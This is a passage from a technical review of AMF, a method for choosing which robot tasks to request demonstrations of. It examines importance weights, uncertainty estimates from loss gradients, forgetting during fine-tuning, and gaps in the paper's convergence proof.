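The same problem arises in off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would perform using data collected by another. In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) explain that the variance of a product of importance weights can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. Dividing these products by their sum often reduces the variance but generally doesn't prevent the exponential growth.

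### Wrong likelihoods and missing states

The derivation uses the expert's action probabilities, which the learner does not know, so AMF substitutes the learner's current policy. If the expert always goes right to fetch a napkin, it never enters the kitchen, but the learner in the earlier example still estimates 1.4 kitchen visits. The learner's policy, and therefore the estimated occupancy, is likely to be least accurate for tasks the expert has not demonstrated.

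The estimate cannot include a state that no demonstration reached, even if the likelihoods are perfect. If every demonstration so far went to the kitchen, the estimated number of pantry visits is zero for every task. The learner can still detect that fetching a tin is unfamiliar, because its policy takes the task as an input and it may be uncertain how the expert would act in the kitchen when asked for a tin. But its score for a demonstration of that task leaves out everything it would learn from the expert's actions in the pantry.

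### Initial demonstrations, clipping and all-or-nothing weights

Bagatella and colleagues start by requesting one demonstration of each task. This provides some states from every task and puts an upper limit on every weight. With five tasks and 20 queries, it uses a quarter of the budget. When there are too many tasks for this, they suggest choosing the first few at random.

In the Gaussian-process experiments, log-probabilities are also clipped to between $-12$ and 0. The paper does not specify whether the clipping applies to whole trajectories or to each of the five actions separately. In the first case, no likelihood can be more than $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, times another. In the second, the limit is $e^{60}$. Clipping reduces the variance but introduces a bias. For example, if a trajectory's log-probability is below $-12$ under every task, clipping makes all its likelihoods equal,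 so its weight is 1 for every task.

For neural networks that output a single action, the method treats the output as the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and clips only to avoid numerical errors. The choice of standard deviation has a large effect. Suppose one task's policy predicts every recorded action exactly and another's is off by 0.2 at each step. Over 50 steps, a standard deviation of 1 makes the trajectory $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely under the first task. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio would be $e^{100}$. A standard deviation of 1 therefore keeps the weights moderate, but it is a fixed setting, not an estimate of how much the expert's actions vary.

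This approach did not work as well for Octo, a large robot policy that generates its actions by diffusion. Bagatella and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to samples of its actions, but got better results with a simpler rule that gives each trajectory a weight of 1 for the task it demonstrates and 0 for every other task. The rule needs no likelihoods, but it cannot score a task that has no demonstration, so it is practical only when there are few tasks.

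The all-or-nothing rule also differs from the general formula, which would give each of a task's $k$ demonstrations a weight of $(n-1)/k$ if no other task could have produced them. With weights of 1, a target task with four demonstrations counts four times as much in the sum as a task with one, unless the learner also divides by $k$. When Römer and colleagues reimplemented AMF as a baseline, they averaged over each task's own demonstrations. Their policies use flow matching, which turns random noise into an action in small steps, and exact likelihoods for such models take too much computation when the actions have many dimensions.

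### How the weights change over rounds

Bagatella and colleagues checked the weights at several stages of training. In the Gaussian-process simulation, they took one demonstration of each of four tasks and plotted its weight for tasks all around the circle after one, five and nine rounds. The weights were uninformative at first but, with suitable clipping, became more accurate within a few rounds. For the neural networks, they took one demonstration of each task in FrankaKitchen and Metaworld and computed its weight for every task after one, 10 and 19 rounds. Early weights were again inaccurate, especially for tasks with few demonstrations, and improved as the policy learned to distinguish the tasks.

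This is weak evidence that the estimator works. It shows that the weights can eventually match demonstrations to tasks, but the all-or-nothing rule does this from the start using the task labels. It does not measure the error in the estimated occupancy or how often that error changes the learner's choice. The early inaccuracy is also a problem, since a learner with 20 queries has used half of them by round 10.

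### Weighting states instead of trajectories

In reinforcement learning, *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) similarly reuses a trajectory collected for one goal to learn about another. It points out that each reward needs a likelihood ratio only up to the previous action, because later actions cannot affect it. AMF could likewise weight each state by the ratio for only the actions before it, which would need no new data. At a ratio of 1.1 per step, the state at step 10 would then have a weight of 2.6 instead of 117. This would reduce the variance for the early states of the target tasks, but it would hardly help with the imagined demonstration, because the information in a demonstration depends on all its states together.

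Liu and colleagues avoid the product by weighting each state by the ratio of its occupancies under the two policies. They give an example with states arranged in a circle, where one policy moves clockwise with probability $\rho$ and the other moves anticlockwise with probability $\rho$. If $\rho=0.9$, each step multiplies the trajectory weight by 9 or by 1/9. But both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so the correct weight for each state is 1.

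The method estimates the ratio $w(s)$ without knowing the dynamics by using the conservation law for discounted occupancies. It looks for a function $w$ that makes the reweighted transitions satisfy this law, and it uses a second function to find the states where they violate it most.

AMF could use such weights for the target tasks, but it would again have to take the probability of each recorded action under the target task from the learner's own policy. It would also need the corresponding probabilities for the pooled demonstrations, and those demonstrations would have to cover the states the expert visits. Twenty demonstrations of 50 steps provide only 1,000 transitions, many nearly identical, from which to learn a function over all states.

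AMF's fixed horizon is closer to the setting of *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019), which estimates a separate state distribution for each step. The estimator's error bound grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially. The analysis assumes a finite number of states, so a robot that relies on camera images would first have to group similar images.

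Neither method can produce the imagined demonstration, because occupancies do not show which states occur in the same trajectory. A three-step demonstration in the toy world yields only two bits, because it never includes both the kitchen and the pantry. A learner that drew states independently from an occupancy that includes both the kitchen and the pantry could draw all three rooms and count three bits.

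### Running the learner in a simulator

A learner with a simulator can generate complete trajectories. It would run its policy on each target task to find the states to weight, and on the candidate task to predict the expert's demonstration. Every run would have equal weight, so the learner would not need to multiply likelihoods, and the runs could reach states that no demonstration contains. However, the simulator would have to reproduce every task.

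As with RAIL, early policies may visit many states that are irrelevant to the expert. Judah and colleagues report that simulating several policies that fit the data reduces this problem, because states that these policies often visit tend to be ones the expert often visits. For AMF, using several policies also captures the learner's uncertainty about the expert's route, which running only its single best guess would leave out. If the learner draws a policy from its current beliefs and runs it in an accurate simulator, it gets a sample from its beliefs about where the expert would go.

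Without a simulator, the learner could run the policy on the real robot, but someone would have to supervise it and reset the scene, and an unreliable policy might break things.

Römer and colleagues need no trajectories because they score only the first observation. Their method, SAVE, measures the policy's uncertainty in a set of possible starting scenes for each task, before anyone has demonstrated it. Starting scenes do not depend on the policy, so this removes the circularity. However, the method can miss tasks that look easy at the start and become difficult later, such as those where the robot has to push one object against another. It also does not estimate how much the learner would learn about other tasks from a demonstration of one.

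## Estimating the policy's uncertainty

Trajectories show the learner which states matter. To score a request, the learner also has to estimate its uncertainty about the expert's action in each of those states and how much a demonstration would reduce it. A Gaussian process gives both quantities exactly under its own assumptions. A neural network normally outputs an action without a measure of uncertainty, so Bagatella and colleagues build an approximate Gaussian process from the network.

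### Scoring with a Gaussian process

The kernel compares state-task pairs, so it can treat gripping a cup for one task as similar to gripping it for another. To score a candidate, the learner adds the states of an imagined demonstration to those the expert has already labelled and recomputes the variance at each target state. It doesn't have to guess the expert's actions, because they don't affect the variance.

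For example, suppose a robot has three equally important tasks: reaching for a cup on the left, in the middle or on the right of a shelf. Each task takes a single step. The three actions and the noise each have variance 1. The actions for neighbouring cups have a correlation of 0.6, and those for the two outer cups have a correlation of 0.2.

| Imagined demonstration | Variance left (left, middle, right cup) | Information, summed over the tasks |
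|---|---|---|
| left cup | 0.50, 0.82, 0.98 | 0.66 bits |
| middle cup | 0.82, 0.50, 0.82 | 0.79 bits |
| right cup | 0.98, 0.82, 0.50 | 0.66 bits |

The learner requests the middle cup first, because that demonstration also helps with both neighbours. A second demonstration of the middle cup would then add 0.40 bits and one of an outer cup 0.51, so the learner requests an outer cup next. It can make this second choice before the expert starts demonstrating. An early draft of the paper by Bagatella and colleagues uses this property to select several demonstrations per round, conditioning each choice on those already selected. When they tried batches of one to four with neural policies and a total of 20 demonstrations, larger batches were not necessarily better.

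### Turning a network into a kernel

Common ways to estimate a network's uncertainty include dropout, which randomly switches off units, and ensembles, which compare several networks. A pre-trained robot policy may support neither. Its owner could fine-tune slightly perturbed copies of the policy as an ensemble, but Bagatella and colleagues point out that disagreement between the copies would not reflect what was in the pre-training data. Those data are usually unavailable or too large to handle, so the learner cannot consult them.

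AMF's neural version needs only a policy that it can differentiate. It works as follows:

1. Approximate the policy as a linear function $\beta^{\top}\phi_\theta(s,c)$. The embedding $\phi_\theta(s,c)$ is a list of $p$ numbers that the network, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to a state and task.
2. Treat the weights $\beta$ as unknown, with independent standard normal priors. The covariance between the outputs at $x=(s,c)$ and $x'=(s',c')$ is then the inner product of their embeddings, $k_\theta(x,x')=\langle\phi_\theta(x),\phi_\theta(x')\rangle$, which serves as the kernel.
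3. For each candidate task, imagine a demonstration and collect its states in a list $X$.
4. Compute how much variance labels at those states would remove from each target state $x_t$, and add up the results:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} k_\theta(x_t,X)\big[k_\theta(X,X)+\sigma_\varepsilon^2\mathbf I\big]^{-1}k_\theta(X,x_t).$$

As before, the learner averages this sum over target tasks and trajectories. It requests the task with the highest score.

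In principle, $X$ also contains every earlier demonstration. Bagatella and colleagues note that fine-tuning the network can replace conditioning on these demonstrations, because it changes the embeddings. Leaving out 20 earlier demonstrations of 50 steps each shrinks the matrix to invert from 1,050 rows to 50.

The conference version of the paper mistakenly prints "arg min" in front of the expression at this step, which would select the demonstration that removes the least variance. The early draft has a maximum there, as the derivation requires. The experiments almost certainly used the maximum too, since AMF mostly requested tasks missing from pre-training, where there was the most variance to remove.

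### What a loss gradient measures

The method depends heavily on the choice of embedding. Bagatella and colleagues use loss gradients, which Ash and colleagues introduced to active learning in 2020. The embedding of a state is the gradient of the training loss there with respect to the network's parameters. For a one-dimensional action $a$, a network output $f_\theta(x)$ and the loss $\frac12(f_\theta(x)-a)^2$, it is

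$$\phi_\theta(x)=\big(f_\theta(x)-a\big)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x).$$

The first factor is the network's error. The second measures how strongly the output depends on each parameter. If the error is 0.5 at an unfamiliar cupboard and 0.05 at a familiar one, and the second factor has the same length at both, the unfamiliar cupboard's embedding is ten times as long and its variance a hundred times as large.

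A small training step on $x'$ lowers the loss at $x$ by approximately the step size times the inner product of the two states' embeddings, $\langle\phi_\theta(x),\phi_\theta(x')\rangle$. States therefore count as related if training on one would change the loss at the other. A linear model built on loss gradients describes changes in the loss, so its variance is not the variance of the expert's action. The score is better understood as a rough measure of how much training on a demonstration could affect the errors in the target tasks.

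Loss gradients also carry some information about pre-training. The prior on $\beta$ is the same in every direction, so any information about which tasks the policy has trained on must come from the embeddings. Loss gradients provide it because they are small wherever the policy already predicts the expert well.

Unlike the Gaussian process, the neural version needs an action at every state to compute an error. A state taken from a pancake demonstration comes with the pancake action, which may be wrong for an omelette. If the learner uses that action, a policy that already outputs the correct omelette action will appear to make an error. Accurate importance weights would give such a trajectory little influence, but the weights are often inaccurate early in training.

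Errors on training data are also a poor guide to errors elsewhere. After fine-tuning on a demonstration of picking up a cup, a network may reproduce the demonstrated actions almost perfectly and still fail if the cup is moved. This is probably why Bagatella and colleagues found it helpful to select tasks with a separate copy of the policy that isn't trained on the initial demonstrations. Those demonstrations, one for each task, then act as a small validation set.

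The learner must also choose the noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. In the heavy-door example, all 50 labels in a demonstration concern one unknown force of variance 1. With a noise variance of 1, the demonstration removes 98% of that variance and a single label removes 50%. With a noise variance of 1,000, the demonstration removes about 48 times as much as a single label. A high setting therefore makes repeated labels of the same unknown look almost as useful as labels of different unknowns. In the early draft's experiments, setting the noise variance too high made the selection somewhat greedier and caused it to settle too soon, but performance was fairly stable across two orders of magnitude.

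### Variances in place of logarithms

Bagatella and colleagues present the neural score as a reformulation of the entropy criterion, but the two can rank demonstrations differently. Entropy depends on the logarithm of the variance, so the entropy criterion ranks demonstrations by the proportional reduction in variance, while the neural score sums the variances and so ranks them by the absolute reduction.

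Suppose two target states have embeddings $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which give them variances of 4 and 1. Demonstration A contains one state with embedding $(1,0)$, and demonstration B contains one with embedding $(0,3)$. The noise variance is 1.

| Demonstration | Effect on the target variances | Variance removed | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 falls to 2 | 2.0 | 0.50 bits |
| B | 1 falls to 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.66 bits |

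The neural score picks A and the entropy criterion picks B. With a single target state, they would always make the same choice, because a lower variance has a lower logarithm.

The change may well improve imitation. If the variances are right, A lowers the expected squared error more than B does. VTL also minimises the sum of variances, so using the neural score would not lead to repeated queries about the heavy door, as using the entropy form does. However, AMF's convergence theorem covers the information criterion, so it does not apply to the algorithm used with the neural policies.

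### Testing other embeddings

Bagatella and colleagues tested how much the uncertainty estimate matters by replacing loss gradients with two alternatives in FrankaKitchen and Metaworld. Pre-training covered either all the tasks or only some of them.

One alternative uses last-layer embeddings, the activations that feed the network's output. The output of many networks is exactly linear in these activations, so the first step of the method is exact. Computing them also requires no action labels. However, their length depends on how strongly the units respond, which may be unrelated to whether the policy is right. A task that the policy was trained on a thousand times and one it has never seen can have equally long embeddings, and therefore equal variances.

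The other alternative is dropout. The learner makes several predictions for the same state, each with different units switched off, and uses their spread to estimate its uncertainty.

Both alternatives generally led to lower success rates than loss gradients. According to the early draft, they also tended to settle on poor tasks early. This is evidence that the estimate matters, although the comparison does not isolate its effect.

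The dropout variant in particular changes the acquisition rule as well. It requests the task with the highest prior entropy,

$$c_n=\arg\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\ \mathbb E_{(s_0,\dots)\sim\tau(c)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathcal H\big(\pi(s_t,c)\mid D_{n-1}\big)\right],$$

which is the learner's present uncertainty about that task. No imagined demonstration enters the formula. The three cups would all score the same, because each action has a variance of 1, and nothing would favour the middle cup for what it reveals about its neighbours. The formula also leaves out the target weights, so it could select a task that the robot rarely has to perform. Its poor results could come from dropout, from prior entropy or from both.

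In a cleaner test, the learner would switch off the same units for every state in a given pass. Many such passes would give covariances between the predicted actions at different states, and AMF's score could use these covariances directly as a kernel. Alternatively, the test could use prior entropy with the loss-gradient kernel.

The comparison with last-layer embeddings is more informative because it keeps the acquisition rule the same. But of the two, only loss gradients use the expert's recorded actions. Bagatella and colleagues also describe the separate copy of the policy only for loss gradients, and that copy may have given loss gradients a further advantage. The experiment measures task success, so it does not show whether any of the three estimates matches the policy's actual errors.

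### Why fine-tuning can destroy knowledge

Adding a label never increases a Gaussian process's variance at any state if the kernel is fixed. Neural networks don't have this guarantee, because training changes parameters that many tasks share. For example, training a policy to make an omelette can ruin its ability to open drawers. Because of this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, a demonstration can make the policy lose more information than it gains.

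Active selection increases the risk of forgetting, because a learner that requests the tasks its pre-training left out will train mostly on those tasks, which moves the training data further from what the policy learned before. Bagatella and colleagues found that, without a remedy, the policy quickly lost its pre-trained skills and choosing tasks adaptively did not help. A learner that detects the loss can request another demonstration, but it then uses its demonstration budget to recover skills it already had.

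Rehearsal, the usual remedy, mixes old examples into the new training data. AMF cannot use it because it has no old examples. Bagatella and colleagues therefore tried penalties that keep the new parameters $\theta$ close to the pre-trained ones $\theta^0$. L2 regularisation adds a multiple of

$$\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2$$

to the loss. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) multiplies each term by an estimate of how sharply the loss rises when that parameter changes, so that the parameters that matter most for old skills move least.

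Neither worked well. Strong penalties stopped the policy from learning the new tasks properly, and weak ones let it forget as much as it would have with no penalty. Intermediate settings led to some of both problems.

The early draft keeps separate fine-tuning parameters for different groups of tasks, so new demonstrations of one group can neither damage nor improve the policy's performance on another. The lack of improvement is a serious drawback because the algorithm's criterion for choosing queries includes what a demonstration of one task, such as making an omelette, teaches the policy about another, such as making pancakes.

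### The adaptive prior

The final version of AMF keeps a frozen copy of the pre-trained policy and blends its actions with those of the fine-tuned policy. If the frozen copy proposes $\bar a$ and the fine-tuned policy proposes $\hat a$, the robot performs

$$a=\alpha(c)\,\hat a+\big(1-\alpha(c)\big)\,\bar a.$$

The learner trains a separate weight $\alpha(c)$, between 0 and 1, for each task. For a continuous range of tasks, a small network can output the weight. Bagatella and colleagues call this technique the adaptive prior.

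The learner fits the weights by minimising the blended action's error on the demonstrations plus a penalty of $\beta\,\alpha(c)$, where $\beta$ is now a fixed constant, set to 0.01 in most experiments. The penalty is there because the fine-tuned policy was trained on the same demonstrations used to evaluate it, which makes it look better than it is.

Suppose that on a new task the expert's action is 1, the frozen policy outputs 0.4 and the fine-tuned policy outputs 0.9. Moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 reduces the squared error from 0.36 to 0.01, which outweighs the penalty of 0.01, so the robot switches to the fine-tuned policy. On an old task where the outputs are 0.98 and 0.99, switching would reduce the squared error by only 0.0003, so $\alpha$ stays at 0. Later damage to the fine-tuned policy then does not affect the robot's performance on that task.

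In one FrankaKitchen run where pre-training had covered mainly the first two of five tasks, AMF requested mostly the other three, whose weights rose to 1. The weights of the two familiar tasks stayed low for most of training, and performance on them did not drop.

However, blending can turn two safe actions into an unsafe one. If the frozen policy steers left around a pillar with an action of $-1$ and the fine-tuned policy steers right with $+1$, a weight of one half gives 0 and the robot hits the pillar. Choosing one of the two actions at random, as earlier methods did, would avoid this. Bagatella and colleagues prefer the average because its training rule also works for policies whose action probabilities are hard to compute. They derive the rule by assuming that actions are normally distributed. They acknowledge that this assumption often fails, but they found the rule effective anyway.

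The blend also has a single weight for the whole task, so it cannot use each policy for the part it does well, such as the old policy for reaching a drawer and the new one for opening it.

Larger models may need less protection against forgetting. Octo, the large diffusion-based policy, forgot so little during fine-tuning that the adaptive prior was almost unnecessary. But Bagatella and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, and they fine-tuned only the part of the network that outputs actions.

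### Generative policies and several valid actions

Diffusion and flow-matching policies can produce different actions in the same state, which is useful at the pillar but makes their uncertainty harder to interpret.

The sampled actions can be equally spread out at the pillar and at the unfamiliar cupboard. Their spread corresponds to predictive entropy, the first term of BALD. The second term would distinguish the two cases, but samples from a single trained policy do not provide it.

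Loss gradients do not cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty either. When a policy gives each of two options a probability of one half, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the options' scores is $(-\frac12,\frac12)$ if the expert picks the first option and $(\frac12,-\frac12)$ if it picks the second. Its length is the same at the pillar and at the cupboard. Training then shrinks the gradient at the cupboard, where the expert always does the same thing, but not at the pillar, where the best possible prediction is still one half.

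Whether this wastes queries depends on how the learner accounts for earlier demonstrations. Suppose the variance at the pillar is 1 and the noise variance is 1. If the learner accounts for earlier demonstrations only through fine-tuning, another label at the pillar appears to reduce the variance by 0.5 in every round. If it also keeps nine earlier labels from the pillar in $X$, the remaining variance is 0.1, and a tenth label reduces it by only 0.009. Keeping the old demonstrations in the calculation would therefore stop most of the repeated requests, but it would require a larger matrix.

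The same question arises for rules that rank tasks by the policy's uncertainty in each task's starting scene, such as the one from Römer and colleagues. If a scene has two equally good first moves, the rule will direct requests to that task unless the uncertainty estimate excludes that kind of variety.

A committee of generative policies could distinguish the two cases, as in BALD, because each member would generate both routes at the pillar, but the members would disagree at the cupboard. Bagatella and colleagues suggest that AMF would benefit from training ensembles during pre-training, when the members can still learn from the full data.

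AMF's experiments provide little evidence about this problem. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning in FrankaKitchen and scripts in Metaworld, and neither is likely to vary its approach as much as a person would. People provided the demonstrations in Robomimic, where Bagatella and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion policy. That experiment compared success rates under AMF and uniform selection, but did not check whether AMF used requests on states where the expert simply had more than one good option.

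## The convergence guarantee and its assumptions

If a learner follows AMF's criterion, Bagatella and colleagues prove, its return approaches the expert's as demonstrations accumulate. They extend the variance bound that Hübotter and colleagues proved for single labels. Let $J^{\pi^*}$ be the expert's expected return over the target tasks, and $J^{\pi_n}$ the expected return of a policy learned from $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each. With high probability,

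$$J^{\pi^*}-J^{\pi_n}\ \le\ C\,\frac{\gamma_{Hn}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $n$. The quantity $\gamma_{Hn}$, which has nothing to do with the discount factor $\gamma$, is the maximum information gain: the most information about the expert policy that any $Hn$ labels could provide, whichever states they came from.

If the only task is pushing the heavy door, with one unknown force and 50 labels per demonstration, then $\gamma_{Hn}=\frac12\log_2(1+50n)$. That is about 5 bits for 20 demonstrations and 8.3 bits for 2,000. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives 1.11 and 0.19, so a hundred times as many demonstrations make the bound six times smaller.

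### From information to return

Let $\Gamma_n$ be the highest score of any task after $n$ demonstrations. If the highest score never rises from one round to the next, the latest is no larger than the average so far. The learner always requested the highest-scoring task, so the scores add up to the total information that the demonstrations provide about the target actions. For each of the $H$ target steps, that total is at most $\gamma_{Hn}$. Therefore

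$$\Gamma_n\le\frac{H\,\gamma_{Hn}}{n}.$$

For the door after 20 demonstrations, this limit is 12.5 bits. The actual score is 1.8 bits.

The next step turns low scores into low variance. Suppose the learner is still very uncertain about the expert's action in state $s$ of task $c$. A demonstration of $c$ may pass through $s$ and label that action, so $c$ should have a high score. Since no score exceeds $\Gamma_n$, the variance cannot be large either:

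$$\sigma_n^2(s,c)\ \le\ (1+\epsilon)\,\frac{2\bar\sigma^2\,\Gamma_n}{\tau_{\min}^2}.$$

Here $\bar\sigma^2$ is the largest sum of prior variance and noise variance, and $\tau_{\min}$ is the smallest probability, over all states and tasks, that a demonstration of the task visits the state. It enters twice because both the demonstration and the target trajectory have to visit $s$. The factor $1+\epsilon$ allows for chance differences between the trajectories the expert produced and those it might have produced. (The formula measures information in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.)

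As in the theorem for single labels, the error in the learner's action is then at most $\beta_n\sigma_n$, where $\beta_n$ grows like $\sqrt{\gamma_{Hn}}$. Multiplying $\beta_n$ by $\sqrt{\Gamma_n}$, which is at most $\sqrt{H\gamma_{Hn}/n}$, gives the rate $\gamma_{Hn}/\sqrt n$.

Finally, the proof converts action error into lost return with a result from *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022). The result bounds the lost return by the average distance between the expert's and imitator's actions, multiplied by $L_Q/(1-\gamma)$, where $L_Q$ is the steepest slope of the value function, which gives the expected future return. Earlier bounds treated any difference, however small, between two deterministic actions as complete disagreement.

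### How fast the information grows

The bound vanishes only if $\gamma_{Hn}$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. In their informal summary, Bagatella and colleagues give a weaker condition: the imitator eventually matches the expert if $\gamma_{Hn}$ is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $n$. This is not enough, because if $\gamma_{Hn}$ grew like $n^{0.7}$, which is sublinear, the bound would grow like $n^{0.2}$. In the formal theorem, they claim convergence only for logarithmic growth, as with a linear kernel.

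*Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026) establishes the growth rates, up to constant factors, for two other common kinds of kernel. Below, $d$ is the dimension of the input, which for AMF is the state and task together.

| Kernel | Growth of the maximum information gain with $n$ labels | Does it grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with a fixed number of features | $\log n$ | yes |
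| Squared exponential | $(\log n)^{d+1}/(\log\log n)^d$ | yes |
| Matérn with smoothness $\nu$ | $n^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ | only if $\nu>d/2$ |

Bagatella and colleagues used the squared exponential kernel, which describes extremely smooth functions, in their Gaussian-process simulation. Matérn kernels allow rougher functions, and $\nu$ is commonly set to 1/2, 3/2 or 5/2. Even with $\nu=5/2$, AMF's bound vanishes only if the input has at most four dimensions. If the input were a robot arm's seven joint angles, the bound would grow like $n^{1/12}$.

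Sharper estimates of $\gamma_{Hn}$ have extended the theorem to more cases. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) bounded the growth for Matérn kernels by $n^{d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))}\log n$. With four dimensions and $\nu=5/2$, the exponent is 0.8, which is too large for AMF's bound to shrink. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, closed most of the gap to the known lower bounds, and the sharp exponent in this case is 4/9. AMF's bound then shrinks like $n^{-1/18}$, so halving it takes about 262,000 times as many demonstrations.

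These rates describe the most informative labels possible. Demonstrations that follow a few narrow paths may contain far less information, so the learner's error can shrink even when the bound does not.

AMF's neural version has a linear kernel, but the logarithmic rate begins only when there are many more labels than features. If the features are gradients for every network parameter, the weights between two layers of 256 units contribute 65,536 features, while twenty demonstrations of 50 steps provide only 1,000 labels.

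The requirement is stricter than sublinear growth because $\beta_n$ contributes a second factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_{Hn}}$. According to Janz and colleagues, such confidence widths cannot in general avoid this dependence when the learner collects its inputs one after another. The requirement is milder for some other problems. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) bounds the total reward lost over $T$ steps by a quantity of order $\sqrt{\gamma_T\,T\log T}$, so the average loss per step would vanish even if $\gamma_T$ grew like $T^{0.7}$. But that learner observes rewards, so the result does not transfer to AMF.

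### What the theorem assumes

The expert has to be a fixed, smooth function of the state and task, with independent noise added to each action. "Smooth" means that the kernel can represent the function with a finite norm. The expert that passes the pillar on either side at random does not meet this condition, because its actions do not vary around a single intended action. A gripper that snaps shut on contact may not meet it either.

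The guarantee also assumes that the environment is smooth, so a small change in the state or action changes the next state only slightly. The starting states and the randomness in each transition must also stay within a limited range. Many household tasks violate the smoothness assumption. For example, pushing a mug a millimetre further can make it fall off a table instead of staying at the edge.

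Smooth dynamics do not guarantee a smooth value function. One known sufficient condition is

$$\gamma L_P(1+L_\pi)<1,$$

where $L_P$ and $L_\pi$ limit how strongly the next state and the expert's action respond to small changes. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_\pi=1$, $L_P$ would have to be below about 0.505. Maran and colleagues call the condition "very demanding and often unrealistic".

Maran and colleagues give an example with a single possible action. The state is a number between $-1$ and $1$, the reward equals the state, and each step moves the state 15% further from zero until it reaches $-1$ or $1$. With a discount factor of 0.75, the value function's slope at zero is about 7.27. With a discount factor of 0.9, the slope is infinite, because small differences between states grow faster than the discount shrinks them. They also prove a weaker bound for value functions that are continuous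 but not smooth. This bound guarantees slower convergence for less smooth value functions.

Another assumption is that small changes in past trajectories only slightly change the information in a new demonstration. The last is diminishing informativeness, meaning that the highest score never rises. Bagatella and colleagues do not prove this. Hübotter and colleagues prove diminishing returns for Gaussian processes when every input the learner can query is also a target, but their proof concerns information about all the targets jointly. AMF adds up the information about each target action separately, so the proof does not apply.

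A variation on an example from Hübotter and colleagues shows the difference. Let $Y$ and $Z$ be independent actions that the expert can demonstrate, and let $X$ be an action that it cannot. Each has variance 1, and $X$ has a correlation of 0.7 with both $Y$ and $Z$. All three are targets, and the label noise has variance 0.01. Ignoring the equal target weights, a label of $Y$ provides 3.33 bits about $Y$ and 0.48 about $X$, for a score of 3.81. A label of $Z$ then provides 3.33 bits about $Z$ and 2.06 about $X$, for a score of 5.39. The score rises because $X$ is almost a combination of $Y$ and $Z$, and knowing only one of them leaves most of $X$ uncertain. The joint information gain would be 3.33 bits for each label.

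Hübotter and colleagues can drop the assumption from their own bound on the information per round by multiplying the bound by the largest ratio between the latest information gain and any earlier one. A learner with a Gaussian process can compute this ratio as it runs. In this example, the ratio for AMF's score would be about 1.4. A similar factor could probably replace AMF's assumption, and the rate would still hold as long as the factor stayed bounded.

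### The size of the constants

The theorem's constant $C$ can be enormous. One reason is the allowance for chance differences between trajectories,

$$\epsilon=8H^{3/2}\big(1+\max(L_P,L_\pi)\big)^{H}\,e,$$

where $e$ is the size of the largest random variation in starting states, actions or transitions. If $L_P$ and $L_\pi$ are both 1, a small difference between two demonstrations can double at every step. Over 50 steps that gives $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. With $e=0.001$, $\epsilon$ is about $3\times10^{15}$, and its square root multiplies the bound on the lost return by about 56 million. Since the bound shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt n$, offsetting that factor alone would take about $3\times10^{15}$ demonstrations.

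The printed formula gives too small a value for less stable systems. If $L_P$ and $L_\pi$ are both 2, the recurrence in the proof allows differences to grow sixfold per step, but the formula allows only threefold growth. The last line of the derivation combines two $H$-th powers into a single $H$-th power, but the exponent should be $2H$.

The return bound also contains $1/\tau_{\min}$. A demonstration of $H$ steps visits at most $H$ different states, so with $M$ possible states $\tau_{\min}$ is at most $H/M$. Dividing the range of each of seven joints into ten positions gives ten million states. With 50 steps, $1/\tau_{\min}$ is at least 200,000. In a continuous space, the probability of visiting one exact state is usually zero, which makes the bound infinite. A useful version would have to count visits near a state and rely on the kernel to generalize from them to that state.

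Restricting the minimum to states the expert visits does not fully solve this. Maran and colleagues average the action error over the expert's states, but this requires the imitator's value function to be smooth. Bagatella and colleagues assume smoothness only for the expert's value function, so they must average over the states the imitator visits. Those can include states the expert never visits, which are the source of behavioural cloning's compounding errors. In the toy world, the pantry can be one such state, and $\tau_{\min}$ is zero there.

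The variance bound also omits the target weights. As printed, it applies to every task, even one with zero weight. But AMF may never request such a task, in which case the learner's uncertainty about it need not fall. Dividing the bound by the task's target weight would correct this. With five equally likely tasks, the bound would become five times larger.

### A step that does not follow

The formal criterion averages over possible expert demonstrations, but the learner's variance depends on the actual ones, so the proof has to compare the two. Lemma A.4 in the paper shows that changing the past trajectories changes the information about one action by at most $\epsilon$. The realised information is therefore at most the expected information plus $\epsilon$. But Lemma A.7, which gives the variance bound, multiplies the expected information by $1+\epsilon$ instead.

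Lemma A.4 limits the realised information to the expected information plus $\epsilon$, while Lemma A.7 uses a limit of the expected information times $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon=0.5$ and the expected information is 0.1 nats, the first limit is 0.6 nats and the second is 0.15. The second limit follows from the first only when the expected information is at least 1 nat, but the proof relies on the expected information falling to zero.

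The step therefore does not hold in general. This judgement comes from reading the proof, not from a published correction. Using the additive bound, and adding up the $H$ steps, the limit on the variance becomes

$$\sigma_n^2(s,c)\ \le\ \frac{2\bar\sigma^2\,(\Gamma_n+H\epsilon)}{\tau_{\min}^2}.$$

The term $H\epsilon$ does not shrink as demonstrations accumulate, so the bound on the lost return does not vanish, and it grows if $\beta_n$ does. AMF may still converge, but the written proof does not establish this when demonstrations vary at random. The step is valid if $\epsilon$ is zero, but that requires the starting states, the transitions and the expert's actions to be deterministic.

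One repair would be to assume that the realised information never exceeds a fixed multiple of the expected information. A proof for the algorithm that Bagatella and colleagues actually run might not need to compare the two quantities, because that algorithm scores tasks using the recorded trajectories. That proof would still have to account for errors in the importance weights, which the theorem leaves out.

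### Smooth noise instead of smooth dynamics

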